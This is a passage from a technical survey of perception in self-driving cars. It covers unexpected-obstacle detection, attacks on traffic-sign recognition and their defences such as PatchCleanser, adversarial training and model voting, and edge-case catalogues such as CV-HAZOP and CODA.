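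*Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues, 2016) combined the stereo method with a neural network to extend its range. The network learned a general class for unexpected obstacles, which have little in common except that they are usually small and at least partly surrounded by road. The combined system detected over 90% of obstacles up to 50 metres away and ran at 22 images a second on the researchers' test car.

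It combines three confidences for each possible obstacle: A from the network, B from the stereo test and C from a simpler depth measurement. It also uses q, the assumed probability of an obstacle before any measurement:

combined confidence = qABC / (qABC + (1 − q)(1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − C))

If the three confidences are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4 and q is 0.5, the combined confidence is 0.78, so the car would probably react. Judging by the data, q should be below 0.01, and at 0.01 the combined confidence would be only about 0.04. Ramos and colleagues chose 0.5 to favour detection. This is reasonable for small obstacles that a car must not hit, but it makes false alarms more likely. The formula also treats the three confidences as independent, although all three come from the same pair of cameras.

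Lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark, but its beams spread out. Beams 0.1 degrees apart are about 9 cm apart at 50 metres, so two or three rows would hit a tyre 20 cm high, but a 5 cm plank could lie between two rows. Researchers also have fewer public tests for lidar data than for camera images. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) compares several image benchmarks for unfamiliar objects but only one three-dimensional set, *Spotting the Unexpected*.

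Occupancy prediction applies the same idea to the whole space around the car. The software divides the space into small boxes, and a neural network estimates the probability that each one is filled. If the boxes are 40 cm cubes, a space 80 metres long, 80 metres wide and 4 metres high contains 400,000 of them. Developers can create the training labels from lidar measurements without naming the objects. The planner avoids paths through boxes that are probably filled, so the car can avoid a fallen wardrobe even if the system has no class for wardrobes.

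The network still learns from examples, so it can miss an object whose shape or appearance is unlike anything in its training data, especially if it uses only cameras. A chain across a driveway is much thinner than a 40 cm box and may barely affect the prediction. The map also does not distinguish a drifting plastic bag from a rock of the same size.

An occupied box also does not show what the object in it will do next. Uber's test car in Tempe detected the pedestrian early enough but predicted her path wrongly. Some occupancy networks also estimate how each box's contents are moving, which would help with someone already crossing the road. Knowing that an object is a child is still useful when the child is standing at the kerb.

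### Naming objects outside the training list

Open-vocabulary detectors accept a list of words instead of a fixed set of classes. Like CLIP, they convert images and text into lists of numbers, and they learn from captioned pictures to give matching images and text similar numbers. To find a mattress, the detector compares each region of the image with the word "mattress" and reports the regions that are similar enough. A developer can add "wheelie bin" to the list without retraining the network.

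The list is still finite, however. If "wardrobe" is not on it, the detector may match a wardrobe to another word or ignore it. General descriptions such as "object on the road" help, but they match less precisely. The names can also be wrong. Without special training, CLIP misnamed most traffic signs.

For driving, researchers have had more success combining language models with anomaly scores. OoDDINO finds whole objects with an open-vocabulary detector, Grounding DINO, and uses them to clean up a noisy map of per-pixel anomaly scores. In the paper's own comparison on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, this raised the underlying method's average precision from 70.6% to 93.1% and cut its false-alarm rate from 2.52% to 0.06%.

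Other methods compare parts of the scene directly with text. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 75.0% on the same test set without additional training, using text prompts for unfamiliar objects. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), combining image and text features raised average precision from 46.0% to 69.5%. Both results are well below OoDDINO's, though differences in evaluation may explain part of the gap. Mu and colleagues add that such models do not explicitly represent where objects belong, so they may recognise a traffic cone without treating its position as a problem.

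Processing speed is another obstacle. The next table shows processing times from Mu and colleagues' comparison and how far a car travels in each time at 90 km/h. S2M passes its anomaly scores to a large general-purpose segmentation model. RbA and LARAD do not need a second large model.

| Method | Time per image | Distance at 90 km/h | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2M | 0.277 s | 6.9 m | RTX A5000 |
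| RbA | 0.183 s | 4.6 m | A100 |
| LARAD | 0.073 s | 1.8 m | RTX 4090 |

The comparison is approximate because the graphics cards differed. Even LARAD processes only about 14 images a second on a powerful desktop card, while many car cameras take 30. Large vision-language models that write an answer are slower. LLaVA took longer than LARAD even on Zhao and colleagues' small crops of signs.

A large, slow model can still help if it doesn't have to process every frame. A fast obstacle detector could make the car slow down at once while the large model determines whether the object is a cardboard box or a concrete block. Waymo similarly divides the work between a fast part and a slower vision-language model. A car travelling at 60 km/h reaches an object 50 metres away in about three seconds, so an answer within half a second would be useful, but only if the fast detector noticed the object.

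### Harmless objects, convincing fakes and safe responses

An unfamiliar object is not necessarily dangerous. Bolte and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that suddenly appears in the sky, which software may not be able to predict but can usually ignore. They define a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that the system cannot predict. Their proposed detector predicts the next video frame and compares it with the real one. It then checks whether the unexpected pixels belong to something relevant, such as a person or vehicle, near the car's path.

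This removes many needless alarms, but their list of relevant classes contains only known road users. An unfamiliar animal could trigger an alarm only if the system mistook it for one of these. They plan to add a separate detector for unknown objects.

A plastic bag is a harder case because it may be directly in the car's path. Benchmarks do not settle how to treat such objects. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that Lost and Found includes "random non-hazards", while Pinggera and colleagues left very flat objects out of their results. To judge whether an object is safe to hit, a car has to estimate the object's weight and hardness, and it can get this wrong, as Waymo's software apparently did with the utility pole.

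The opposite problem is an input that looks familiar but is false. Suppose a classifier with 43 classes gives an ordinary logo a highest raw score of 3, so the logo's energy is between −3 and −6.8. If an attacker alters the logo so that "stop" scores 9 and no other class scores above 2, the energy falls to about −9. A detector that flags any energy above −8 would flag the ordinary logo but accept the altered one. Energy can therefore help against accidental look-alikes, but an attack that raises the target's raw score may also make the image look more familiar. An attacker who knows about the detector can include its score when searching for an effective alteration.

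In other dangerous scenes, every object is familiar and only the sequence of events is unusual. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who steps onto the road from behind a parked construction trailer. The paper recommends methods that predict future frames for such cases, because a detector that examines single images would find nothing unusual.

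Even a correct alarm is useful only if the car has a safe response. Hard braking is a safe response to a rock on an empty road, but it could cause a crash if the object is a bag and a lorry is close behind. A gentler response is to slow down and gather more evidence. With braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 45 metres to stop from 90 km/h and about 20 metres from 60 km/h. Waymo similarly programmed its cars to slow down if they might be in a construction zone.

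The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how rare real hazards are. If a car averages 60 km/h and meets a dangerous unfamiliar object once every 10,000 km, one false alarm an hour would make it slow down needlessly about 167 times for every real hazard. Three a minute would make it do so 30,000 times. A supervising driver would soon learn to ignore such warnings, and passengers in a robotaxi would probably stop using it.

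False alarms do much less harm when a developer searches recorded drives, because each one wastes a few seconds of a reviewer's time instead of making a car brake. Breitenstein and colleagues point out that selecting training and testing scenes automatically saves time and money. The detector can also be large and slow, because its results aren't needed immediately. It will still miss objects that it wrongly classifies as familiar, so developers also need to check a random sample of the remaining footage.

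## Which defences make sign recognition more robust, and at what cost?

Most defences against false signs take extra computing time, lower the software's accuracy on ordinary images or make it miss some real signs. Several work only against accidental look-alikes, or only against one kind of deliberate attack.

### Adding logos and adverts to the training data

The simplest defence is to train the network on examples of things that are not signs. A developer can run the detector over recorded drives in which people have labelled every real sign. Anything else the detector reports is a false positive, so the developer labels it "not a sign", adds it to the training data and retrains the network. After each round, the detector mistakes fewer of the common look-alikes for signs. The network stays the same size, so the car needs no extra computing time.

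Training on negative examples can make a network miss real signs that resemble them. For example, a network that has learned to reject stop signs on billboards may also reject an unusual but genuine one, such as a construction worker's hand-held sign. The developer therefore has to check after each round of training that the network still detects such signs.

There is little published evidence of how well this works for logos. Sehwag and colleagues found that a "background" class helped against altered photographs, but they tested it on animals and vehicles. Most of the sign experiments below use the German collection of 43 sign types, which has no class for anything else, so a defence can do well on it even if it classifies every logo as a sign.

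Some look-alikes need a more specific label than "not a sign". *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera and lidar system from the chip company Qualcomm that also determines whether a sign is "embedded" in a larger panel. The smaller sign's box must lie inside the larger one, and the two must be close together in three dimensions and face the same way. This test had a precision and recall of 0.99. The team designed it for cases such as a speed limit on an information board, but a similar test might identify a stop sign pictured on a billboard if the system also detected the billboard. The system would still have to determine whether the smaller sign applies to the road, because a limit on an information board can be genuine.

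### Requiring agreement over several frames

A car can also wait until a sign has appeared in several frames. Suppose the software accepts a sign only if it detects one in at least three of five frames. If the chance of a detection in each frame is p and the frames are independent, the chance of acceptance is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Object | Chance of detection in one frame | Chance of acceptance |
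|---|---|---|
| Brief glare | 10% | 0.9% |
| Distant, half-hidden real sign | 30% | 16% |
| Logo that closely resembles a sign | 90% | 99% |

The rule makes rare errors rarer but frequent errors almost certain. It also delays or prevents the detection of real signs that are hard to see. Frames are not independent, because a logo that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, so the rule removes fewer errors than the formula predicts.

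Lazar and colleagues measured both effects on recordings they chose for difficult conditions, such as hidden signs and rapid changes of view. They compared a detector that processes single frames with three trackers that link its detections over time. The table gives their precision and recall as approximate counts per 1,000 real signs in the images.

| Method | Real signs found | False detections |
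|---|---|---|
| Single frames | 730 | 380 |
| OC-SORT | 680 | 290 |
| BoostTrack++ | 690 | 270 |
| The team's tracker | 740 | 300 |

The two standard trackers removed roughly a quarter of the false detections but lost 40 to 50 real signs. They are designed for objects that move across the image at a steady speed, but a roadside sign moves and grows faster as the car approaches. The team's tracker allows for this acceleration, so it kept the real signs and removed about a fifth of the false detections. Some of the remaining 300 false detections may be real signs with badly placed boxes, because a detection counted as correct only if its box overlapped enough with the labelled one.

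Requiring the same result across several video frames before accepting a sign fails when the error persists. This can happen with a logo on a pole, an altered image that an attacker has tested on many simulated views, or a sign that stays on a digital billboard for longer than the software waits.

More elaborate checks use motion, and *ADoPT* (2023) describes two of them. AdvIT estimates each pixel's motion between frames and checks whether the results are consistent, while PercepGuard checks whether a detected object's box moves as an object of that class should. Such a check could reject the moon as a traffic light, or a speed plate that stays the same distance ahead on the back of a lorry, but not a restaurant logo on a pole, because the logo moves through the image as a real sign does.

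These checks can also miss attacks that cause only small errors. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. The attack slightly shifted the boxes around vehicles and did not involve signs.

### Filtering images and changing the training

Other defences alter the image, for example by compressing or blurring it, to remove an attacker's pattern before the image reaches the classifier. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) compared nine simple defences on German and American signs, using three attacks that added shadows, patches of light or printed patterns to the signs. Each defence made recognition worse for at least one combination of network, attack and dataset.

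The next table gives some of their results for ResNet-18, a small image network, on German signs. The first row shows its accuracy without a defence, and the other rows show the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Defence | Unaltered signs | Light | Shadow | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 75.8% | 61.4% | 50.4% |
| JPEG compression | −1.8 | −4.6 | −11.8 | +8.7 |
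| Fewer colour levels | −0.05 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −4.7 |
| Random resizing | −22.0 | −8.3 | −29.4 | +0.7 |
| LAMDA | +4.0 | +3.6 | +12.5 | +4.4 |

JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can destroy a printed pattern. But a shadow has little fine detail to remove, so compression only makes the sign harder to read.

The researchers' own method, LAMDA, first uses a vision-language model to describe each type of sign, for example as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. The network is then trained both to name the sign and to produce features that match this description. The developer removes the text part after training, so the network runs as fast as before. LAMDA improved results against all three attacks on every network the researchers tried, but ResNet-18 still misread about 45% of the signs with printed patterns.

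With LAMDA, all four networks reached 99.99% accuracy on unaltered German signs, or about one error in 10,000 images. Other researchers' networks usually make dozens of errors or more on the same number of these images. The test images may have been unusually similar to the training images, so another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the gains.

### Adversarial training

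Adversarial training, which Sitawarin and colleagues used against altered logos, consists of two nested searches:

minimise over θ: average over training images of [maximum over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, x is a training image, y is its correct label and δ is a change to the image. S is the set of changes the developer allows. The loss measures how wrong the network is, and a common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the network's confidence in the correct class.

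The inner search simulates an attacker by looking for the allowed change that raises the loss most. Suppose the network reads a 30 km/h sign with a confidence of 0.95, which gives a loss of 0.05. The inner search finds a change that cuts the confidence to 0.20 and raises the loss to 1.61. The outer search then adjusts θ to lower the loss on this altered image. The old change now works less well, so the inner search has to find a new one in the next round.

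Adversarial training with a ten-step inner search takes roughly eleven times as long as standard training. It also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary signs, by about two percentage points in Sitawarin and colleagues' experiment.

The formula also shows why the protection is narrow. The maximum covers only changes in S. If S contains only small changes to each pixel, it excludes stickers, which change a few pixels a lot. The average covers only training images, which helps explain why Sitawarin and colleagues' training on signs protected less well against altered logos.

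*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) reports an extreme case, in which adversarial training barely reduced the success rate of an attack on sign classifiers and cut accuracy to 51% for one model and below 40% for all the others. The attack used fluorescent markings, which differ from the changes that adversarial training usually covers. Training reduced accuracy far less in Sitawarin and colleagues' work, so the training setup in *The Fluorescent Veil* probably explains part of the loss.

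To defend against stickers, developers most often paste adversarial patches at random places on the training images, according to *IPG* (2025). Testing with the same patches mainly measures whether the network has learned to ignore those particular patterns. *IPG* therefore also repeats the attack on the retrained model to create patches the model has not seen.

### How PatchCleanser guarantees an answer

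A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a certain kind can change the answer for a given image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) is a certified defence against patches, such as stickers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still describes it as the state of the art for classifiers that give each image one label. *PatchCleanser* assumes that the attacker can put any pattern in one square anywhere in the image, and that the defender knows the square's maximum size but not its position.

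The defence hides parts of the image behind blank masks and compares the classifier's predictions. Suppose the image is 32 pixels wide and the patch at most 5. If each mask starts 5 pixels after the previous one, it must be 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 pixels wide. The first mask then covers pixels 1 to 9 and the second covers 6 to 14. A patch that starts at pixel 5 fits behind the first mask, and one that starts at pixel 6 fits behind the second. Six positions across and six down give 36 masks, and at least one of them hides the whole patch wherever it is.

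Now suppose a sticker makes a classifier read a stop sign as an 80 km/h limit. PatchCleanser proceeds as follows:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks in turn and classifies the 36 images. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. Here they disagree. Most masks leave the sticker visible, so the majority answer is "80", but the mask that hides the sticker gives "stop".
3. It keeps the mask that gave "stop" and adds each of the 36 masks as a second one. The sticker stays hidden throughout, so all the answers are "stop", and PatchCleanser returns "stop".
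4. If a minority answer comes from a mask that leaves the sticker visible, one of the second masks will hide the sticker and change the answer. PatchCleanser then discards that minority answer.
5. If no minority answer survives, it returns the majority answer.

The guarantee applies if the classifier reads the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. There are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. A wrong answer can't be unanimous in the first round, because the classifier answers correctly when a mask hides the patch. A wrong minority answer can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch. PatchCleanser can't return a wrong majority answer either, because it first returns the correct minority answer, which passes the second round.

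Researchers can check this condition on a test set, but a car can't check it on the road because it doesn't have the correct label. The share of test images that pass is the certified accuracy, a lower limit on accuracy against any attacker who stays within the assumed limits. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, the best version certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. It classified 83.9% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.8% without the defence.

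### PatchCleanser on traffic signs

Traffic signs are harder to certify because a single mask can hide the part that identifies the sign. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 images of German signs. In a small network with ordinary training, masks at the edge caused error rates of about 3%, while the four central masks caused rates of 50–59%. None of the 651 speed-limit images could be certified, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same when their digits are hidden.

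The researchers then trained the classifiers on images with pairs of masks over them, mostly near the centre. The table shows the effect on ResNet-50, the larger of their two networks. The patch covers 2.4% of the image, equivalent to a sticker about 9 cm wide on a 60 cm sign that fills the image.

| Share of correct answers | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered signs, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
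| Unaltered signs, PatchCleanser | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Signs with a patch, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Signs with a patch, PatchCleanser | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Certified against any such patch | 4.8% | 60.0% |

With ordinary training, PatchCleanser made the results under attack slightly worse. Training with masks greatly increased certified accuracy, to 60.0%, but the complete defence also raised the error rate on unaltered signs from 0.8% to 6.3%. A car passes far more unaltered signs than attacked ones, so on most roads this defence would cause many more errors than it prevents.

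Saxena and colleagues give no separate certified accuracy for speed limits after the new training, so it is also unclear how well the trained network handles them. The network cannot read digits that a mask hides completely, and presumably relies on any fragments that remain visible.

Computing time is another drawback. On ImageNet, the most accurate setting took 672 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 90 km/h travels about 17 metres. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds, or about two metres of travel, but certified only 44.3% of images. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the defence on only some of the video frames or spreading the work over several graphics cards.

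The guarantee also depends on the size, shape and number of the patches. It no longer applies if the real patch is larger than the defender assumed. Larger masks allow for larger patches but hide more of the image. On ImageNet, certified accuracy fell to 20.5% for a patch that covers a quarter of the image. In a test on 500 images, it was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the image and 45.8% for two patches covering 1% each. The number of patches matters in practice because McAfee's researchers began with four stickers on their speed-limit sign.

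PatchCleanser does not protect against a poster that imitates a whole sign, because the attacker controls the entire poster and a mask large enough to hide the attack would leave nothing to classify. It also gives no guarantee for an unaltered logo. The guarantee holds only if the classifier gives the correct answer once the patch is gone, but a logo has no patch to remove and no correct class in a list of signs. If the classifier reads the logo as a stop sign under each of the 36 masks, PatchCleanser returns "stop" at the first step.

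### Voting among different models

Another defence combines the answers of several networks, in the hope that an image that fools one will not fool the others. Gao and colleagues tested this with three networks of different designs, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They call the approach N-version machine learning, after the older practice of having separate teams write the same program so that a bug in one version does not affect the rest.

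Gao and colleagues got better results than a simple majority vote by multiplying each network's confidences by a weight and adding them up. A network gets a higher weight if its errors on test images are rarer and less dangerous. In their first experiment, the weights were 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0.

Suppose a car passes a 30 km/h sign, and the three networks' confidences that it reads "80" are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, with the remainder assigned to "30". A majority vote would choose "80" by two to one. The weighted vote would correctly choose "30", because the total for "80" is 0.126 × 0.9 + 0.301 × 0.6 + 0.573 × 0.2 = 0.41, which leaves 0.59 for "30".

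The weighted vote classified 98.35% of ordinary German signs correctly, compared with 98.16% for the best single network, a difference of about 12 images out of 6,315. When the researchers altered the images with a multi-step attack, the weighted vote classified 62.20% correctly. In separate tests of the single networks, the best one scored 56.77%.

However, those two figures probably come from different altered images. Gao and colleagues also tried a vote in which each network's weight counted only towards its top choice. EfficientNetB0 had more than half the weight, so its choice always won, and on unaltered signs the vote matched EfficientNetB0 alone. But under attack, the vote was correct 60.74% of the time, while EfficientNetB0 alone scored 55.47%. The most likely explanation is that the images in the voting test were made to fool AlexNet, the study's baseline. If so, EfficientNetB0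 alone would have scored about 60.7% on them, and combining the networks' confidences added only about 1.5 points. Combining the confidences did reduce dangerous confusions from 62 to 48.

On ordinary signs, the networks made errors on the same images more often than chance would predict. Their individual error rates were 5.72%, 2.66% and 1.84%. If the errors were independent, at least two networks would be wrong on about 0.3% of images, or 19 of the 6,315. The majority vote was wrong on 2.11%, or about 133 images, seven times as many.

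Some of these images were probably too dark or blurred for any network. But the three networks also learned from the same training images, so they are likely to rely on the same colours and shapes and to have the same gaps. If the training data contained no burger logos, none of the three could have learned that such logos are not signs. Training each network on different data would help. So would giving each one different information, as Nassi and colleagues did in their countermeasure to projected signs. Running three networks also takes roughly three times as much computing as running one of the same size.

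### Maps of known signs

A camera's detection of a stop sign is probably correct if a stored map lists a stop sign at that location. If the map lists none, the camera may have detected a logo. *The Fluorescent Veil* recommends using maps because marking a sign does not change the map.

A car cannot always trust its map over its camera, because the map lacks temporary signs and may be out of date. Lambert and Hays (2022), in *Trust, but Verify*, searched thousands of hours of recordings from a fleet of automated cars for places where the road no longer matched the map. Real changes were so rare that they used simulated ones to train a network to detect mismatches. Because changes are rare, maps are useful most of the time, but it is hard to test what a car does when the map is wrong.

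Cars can update the map themselves by reporting the signs they detect. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) points out that combining the reported positions does not correct a wrong class, such as a stop sign read as a yield sign. If many cars with the same software mistake the same restaurant logo for a stop sign, they could also add a false sign to the map, which would then reinforce the same mistake in other cars.

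### Position, height and reflection

A sign's position is also a clue. An object 40 metres ahead and 10 degrees above horizontal from the camera is about 7 metres higher than the camera, which is plausible for a restaurant logo on a tall pole but not for a stop sign. This check needs the correct distance, which lidar can measure directly, and exceptions for traffic lights and signs above the road. It does not help against a poster at normal sign height.

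Lazar and colleagues tested a rule for deciding from a sign's position whether it applies to the car's road. To pass, a sign had to be within 5 metres of a lane and inside an area drawn around the lanes. The signs that passed included 89% of those that applied, but also a third of those that did not. A car that ignored every sign that failed would miss about one relevant sign in nine.

Lidar can also measure how strongly a surface reflects its light. Real signs have a coating that sends light back towards its source, so they usually return a stronger signal than ordinary paper or painted plastic. Checking for this could help a detector reject many logos and printed posters. A reflective speed plate on a lorry would still pass the check, as would a real sign with a small sticker on it, and a handwritten detour sign might be wrongly rejected. Lazar and colleagues used reflection mainly to find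 distant signs and to recognise the backs of signs, and did not test it on logos. Adding lidar raised their detector's average precision from 0.62 to 0.65.

The researchers report that the system failed to detect 0.49% of labelled signs overall, across 221,068 recorded sequences and more than 2,500 hours of driving. This miss ratio was 1.16% on highways and 0.17% at night, although the researchers caution that people checking the labels may also have overlooked distant signs in the dark.

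The miss ratio does not include false signs, and Lazar and colleagues report no false-sign rate for that run. A system can lower its miss ratio by accepting more doubtful candidates, so the ratio alone doesn't show how reliable the system is. The closest evidence is the tracker test on difficult recordings, where 29% of the reported boxes were wrong and the system missed 26% of the labelled signs. That 26% is so much higher than the large run's 0.49% that the two tests must differ in more than difficulty. The large run may have counted a sign as found if the system detected it at any point in the approach. Outsiders cannot check this because Qualcomm's dataset is private.

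### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence against deliberate attacks has to work when the attacker knows about it. If the defence is a vote among three networks, for example, the attacker would search for an image that fools all three at once. The survey *SoK* (2022) treats resistance to these "adaptive attacks" as one of four aspects for comparing defences for automated driving.

| Defence | Attack aimed at the defence? | What remained |
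|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Sitawarin and colleagues) | Yes, on the retrained network | 2.53% of altered signs and 11.42% of altered logos still worked |
| PatchCleanser on signs (Saxena and colleagues) | The proof covers any single square patch of the assumed size | At least 60.0% correct |
| Four-network check for projected signs (Nassi and colleagues) | Yes, with eight methods | More accurate than its individual networks |
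| LAMDA and nine simple defences (MohajerAnsari and colleagues) | No, the images were made to fool other networks | Unknown |
| Weighted vote (Gao and colleagues) | None described | Unknown |
| Lidar and position checks (Lazar and colleagues) | No attacks tested | Unknown |

PatchCleanser's accuracy may depend heavily on whether the attacker designs patches with the defence in mind. It classified 85.7% of patched signs correctly, but Saxena and colleagues had designed those patches to fool the undefended network. Against patches designed to defeat PatchCleanser itself, its accuracy could be anywhere between 60.0% and 85.7%.

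Combining several different defences makes an attack harder, because the same image has to defeat all of them. But if a car accepts a sign only when every check agrees, it also rejects more real signs. Three independent checks that each reject 5% of real signs would together reject about 14%.

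## How are catalogues of edge cases assembled?

Developers can train and test a defence only on cases that somebody has collected. The choice of cases depends on how the collectors define an edge case, and the usual definitions suit unexpected obstacles better than look-alike images such as restaurant logos.

### Definitions and levels

Bolte and colleagues define an edge case as a relevant object in a relevant location that the system cannot predict. They reason that a car can deal with anything it can predict, however odd it looks. They count only road users as relevant objects, so a misread sign would never qualify.

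Breitenstein and colleagues adopt this definition and sort edge cases into five levels, ordered by how hard they should be to detect.

| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The camera image itself | Low sun blinds the camera, or a leaf sticks to the windscreen |
| Domain | The surroundings as a whole | Heavy snow, or left-hand traffic for a car from continental Europe |
| Object | A single object | A bear in a residential street |
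| Scene | Familiar objects in an unusual place or number | A fallen tree on the road, or a demonstration |
| Scenario | A sequence of events | A car changes lane without signalling and forces others to brake |

They describe 28 such situations in enough detail for a film crew to re-enact them. The levels are broader than the definition. A camera blinded by the sun is a problem even if the scene contains no relevant object. One of the scenarios, a car's first time on a motorway, involves no particular danger, and another example, a rush-hour traffic jam, is not rare.

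Three cases from earlier in this subject's history show where the scheme strains.

| Case | Bolte and colleagues' conditions | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Burger logo beside the road | Fails all three | Object, if any |
| Hopping kangaroo | Relevant location and hard to predict, but animals are not a relevant class | Object, domain or scenario |
| Flooded road | Relevant location, but water is not a relevant class | Domain or scene |

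The logo fits the levels worst because it is an ordinary object in its ordinary place and moves through the image as a fixed object should. Only the software's response is unusual, so nobody can identify the case from the scene alone. The kangaroo fits several levels at once. It is unfamiliar to a system developed in Sweden, it belongs to a different environment, and Volvo's distance error appeared only when the animal hopped. In the flood case, Waymo's car detected the water but drove on, so the failure was in its decision rather than its perception.

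### Listing hazards with guide words

A team can list edge cases before anyone has filmed them. One method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. The team takes an item, one of its parameters and a guide word, and asks what the combination could mean. In an example from *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), the item is a valve, the parameter is flow and the guide word is "too much". *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) lists "no", "more", "less", "part of", "as well as" and "other than" among the most common guide words.

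In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision, using a general model of how a vision system works. For example, the item might be a stop sign and the parameter its appearance to the camera.

| Guide word | Possible edge case |
|---|---|
| No | A lorry hides the sign |
| More | A shop window reflects a second stop sign |
| Less | The sign has faded |
| Part of | A branch covers half of it |
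| As well as | Someone has put a sticker on it |
| Other than | A restaurant logo looks like a stop sign |

The method's main strength, as the last row shows, is that a team working through the list has to consider look-alikes, even if no car has ever braked for one.

The checklist is open to anyone, and Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger invite others to extend it. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* puts the number of entries, or "visual hazards", at over 1,000, while Murschitz (2018) gives about 1,500 in *Testing robustness of Computer Vision*. Developers can use the list to find gaps in a dataset, combine datasets or plan new ones. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) contrast such planning with the common habit of using as much test data as possible, which can add thousands of similar images without covering a missing hazard.

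WildDash, a driving benchmark that several of the same researchers published in 2018, applies the idea by labeling street images with the hazards they contain. Developers can then see which hazards lower a network's score.

*Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) cautions that the results of using guide words depend greatly on the analysts, and that the number of combinations can explode. With 20 items, 10 parameters each and 8 guide words, a team would have 1,600 combinations to discuss, many of them meaningless. The list also doesn't show how often each case occurs, so a reflected stop sign and a faded one look equally important. Each entry is only a description until someone finds or stages a matching image.

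### Searching existing recordings

Researchers can also look for edge cases in recordings they already have. The best-known result is CODA, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*. An object had to meet two criteria:

- **Risk:** it blocks a possible path of the car, or is about to. Static objects off the road, such as trees and buildings, do not count.
- **Novelty:** it belongs to none of the common classes, such as cars and pedestrians, or it is an unusual example of one, such as an oddly shaped cyclist.

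The images came from three public datasets: KITTI from Germany, nuScenes from Singapore and ONCE from China. KITTI and nuScenes already had labels for uncommon objects, so people could check those objects directly. ONCE has a million scenes, so a purpose-built program narrowed them down.

1. The program removes lidar points at ground level and groups the remaining points into objects.
2. It draws a box around each object in the camera image, leaving out objects that are very small or far away.
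3. A segmentation network labels the image, and the program discards boxes that mostly cover background, such as buildings, fences, poles and vegetation.
4. An ordinary detector looks for common road users, and the program discards any box that overlaps with one of its detections.
5. People inspect what is left.

The program cut the million scenes to about 100,000, and people kept 1,057 of those, roughly one in a thousand of the original million. CLIP, the image-and-text network, suggested a label for each object. An annotator then corrected the label and the box, and two others checked the work. The first release had 1,500 scenes with 5,937 edge cases in 34 classes, most of them traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment.

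Some of the program's steps would remove hazards that have caused real crashes. It would remove the utility pole that a Waymo hit in Phoenix because the pole belongs to a background class, and it might remove the gates and chains in a later recall for the same reason. It would probably remove a flooded road along with the ground points. A kangaroo in the lane should remain after all the steps, unless the detector mistakes it for a pedestrian.

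Li and colleagues measured how many edge cases the program misses on the KITTI scenes, which people had selected without using it. The program found 45% of the large edge cases and 24% of the medium-sized ones when its box had to overlap reasonably well with the labelled one. When less overlap was required, it found 64% and 40%. It did much better than the other methods they tried, but a search of this kind can still leave many edge cases in the discarded recordings.

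### How far detectors' scores fell

The researchers then tested standard detectors on CODA and measured average recall, the share of labelled objects that a detector finds, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well its box must fit. They did not use average precision because CODA labels only the edge cases, so a detector that correctly reported ordinary parked cars would seem to make many false detections.

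| Detector and training data | Usual test images | All edge cases | Common classes | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, BDD100K | 40.4% | 12.8% | 27.5% | 9.7% |
| Sparse R-CNN, Waymo | 49.8% | 10.1% | 29.5% | 7.6% |
| ORE, SODA10M | 59.7% | 8.3% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

No detector scored above 12.8% on CODA, and scores were about 28 to 52 percentage points lower than on the usual test images. RetinaNet found just 23.2% of the edge cases even when its boxes only had to overlap the objects moderately well. ORE can report an object as "unknown", but it found few of the novel objects even though the researchers had used CODA itself to calibrate this ability.

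Part of the fall comes from how CODA was built. Detectors learn to ignore objects outside their classes, so a network with no class for traffic cones will do badly on a test full of them. In the ONCE scenes, the fourth step also removed objects that another detector had found, leaving those that such detectors tend to miss. This probably helps explain why RetinaNet scored 10.2% on the ONCE scenes, compared with 12.8% on the whole set. CODA shows that detectors can miss many real obstacles, but its percentages do not measure how often they miss unusual objects on an ordinary drive.

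### CODA with words

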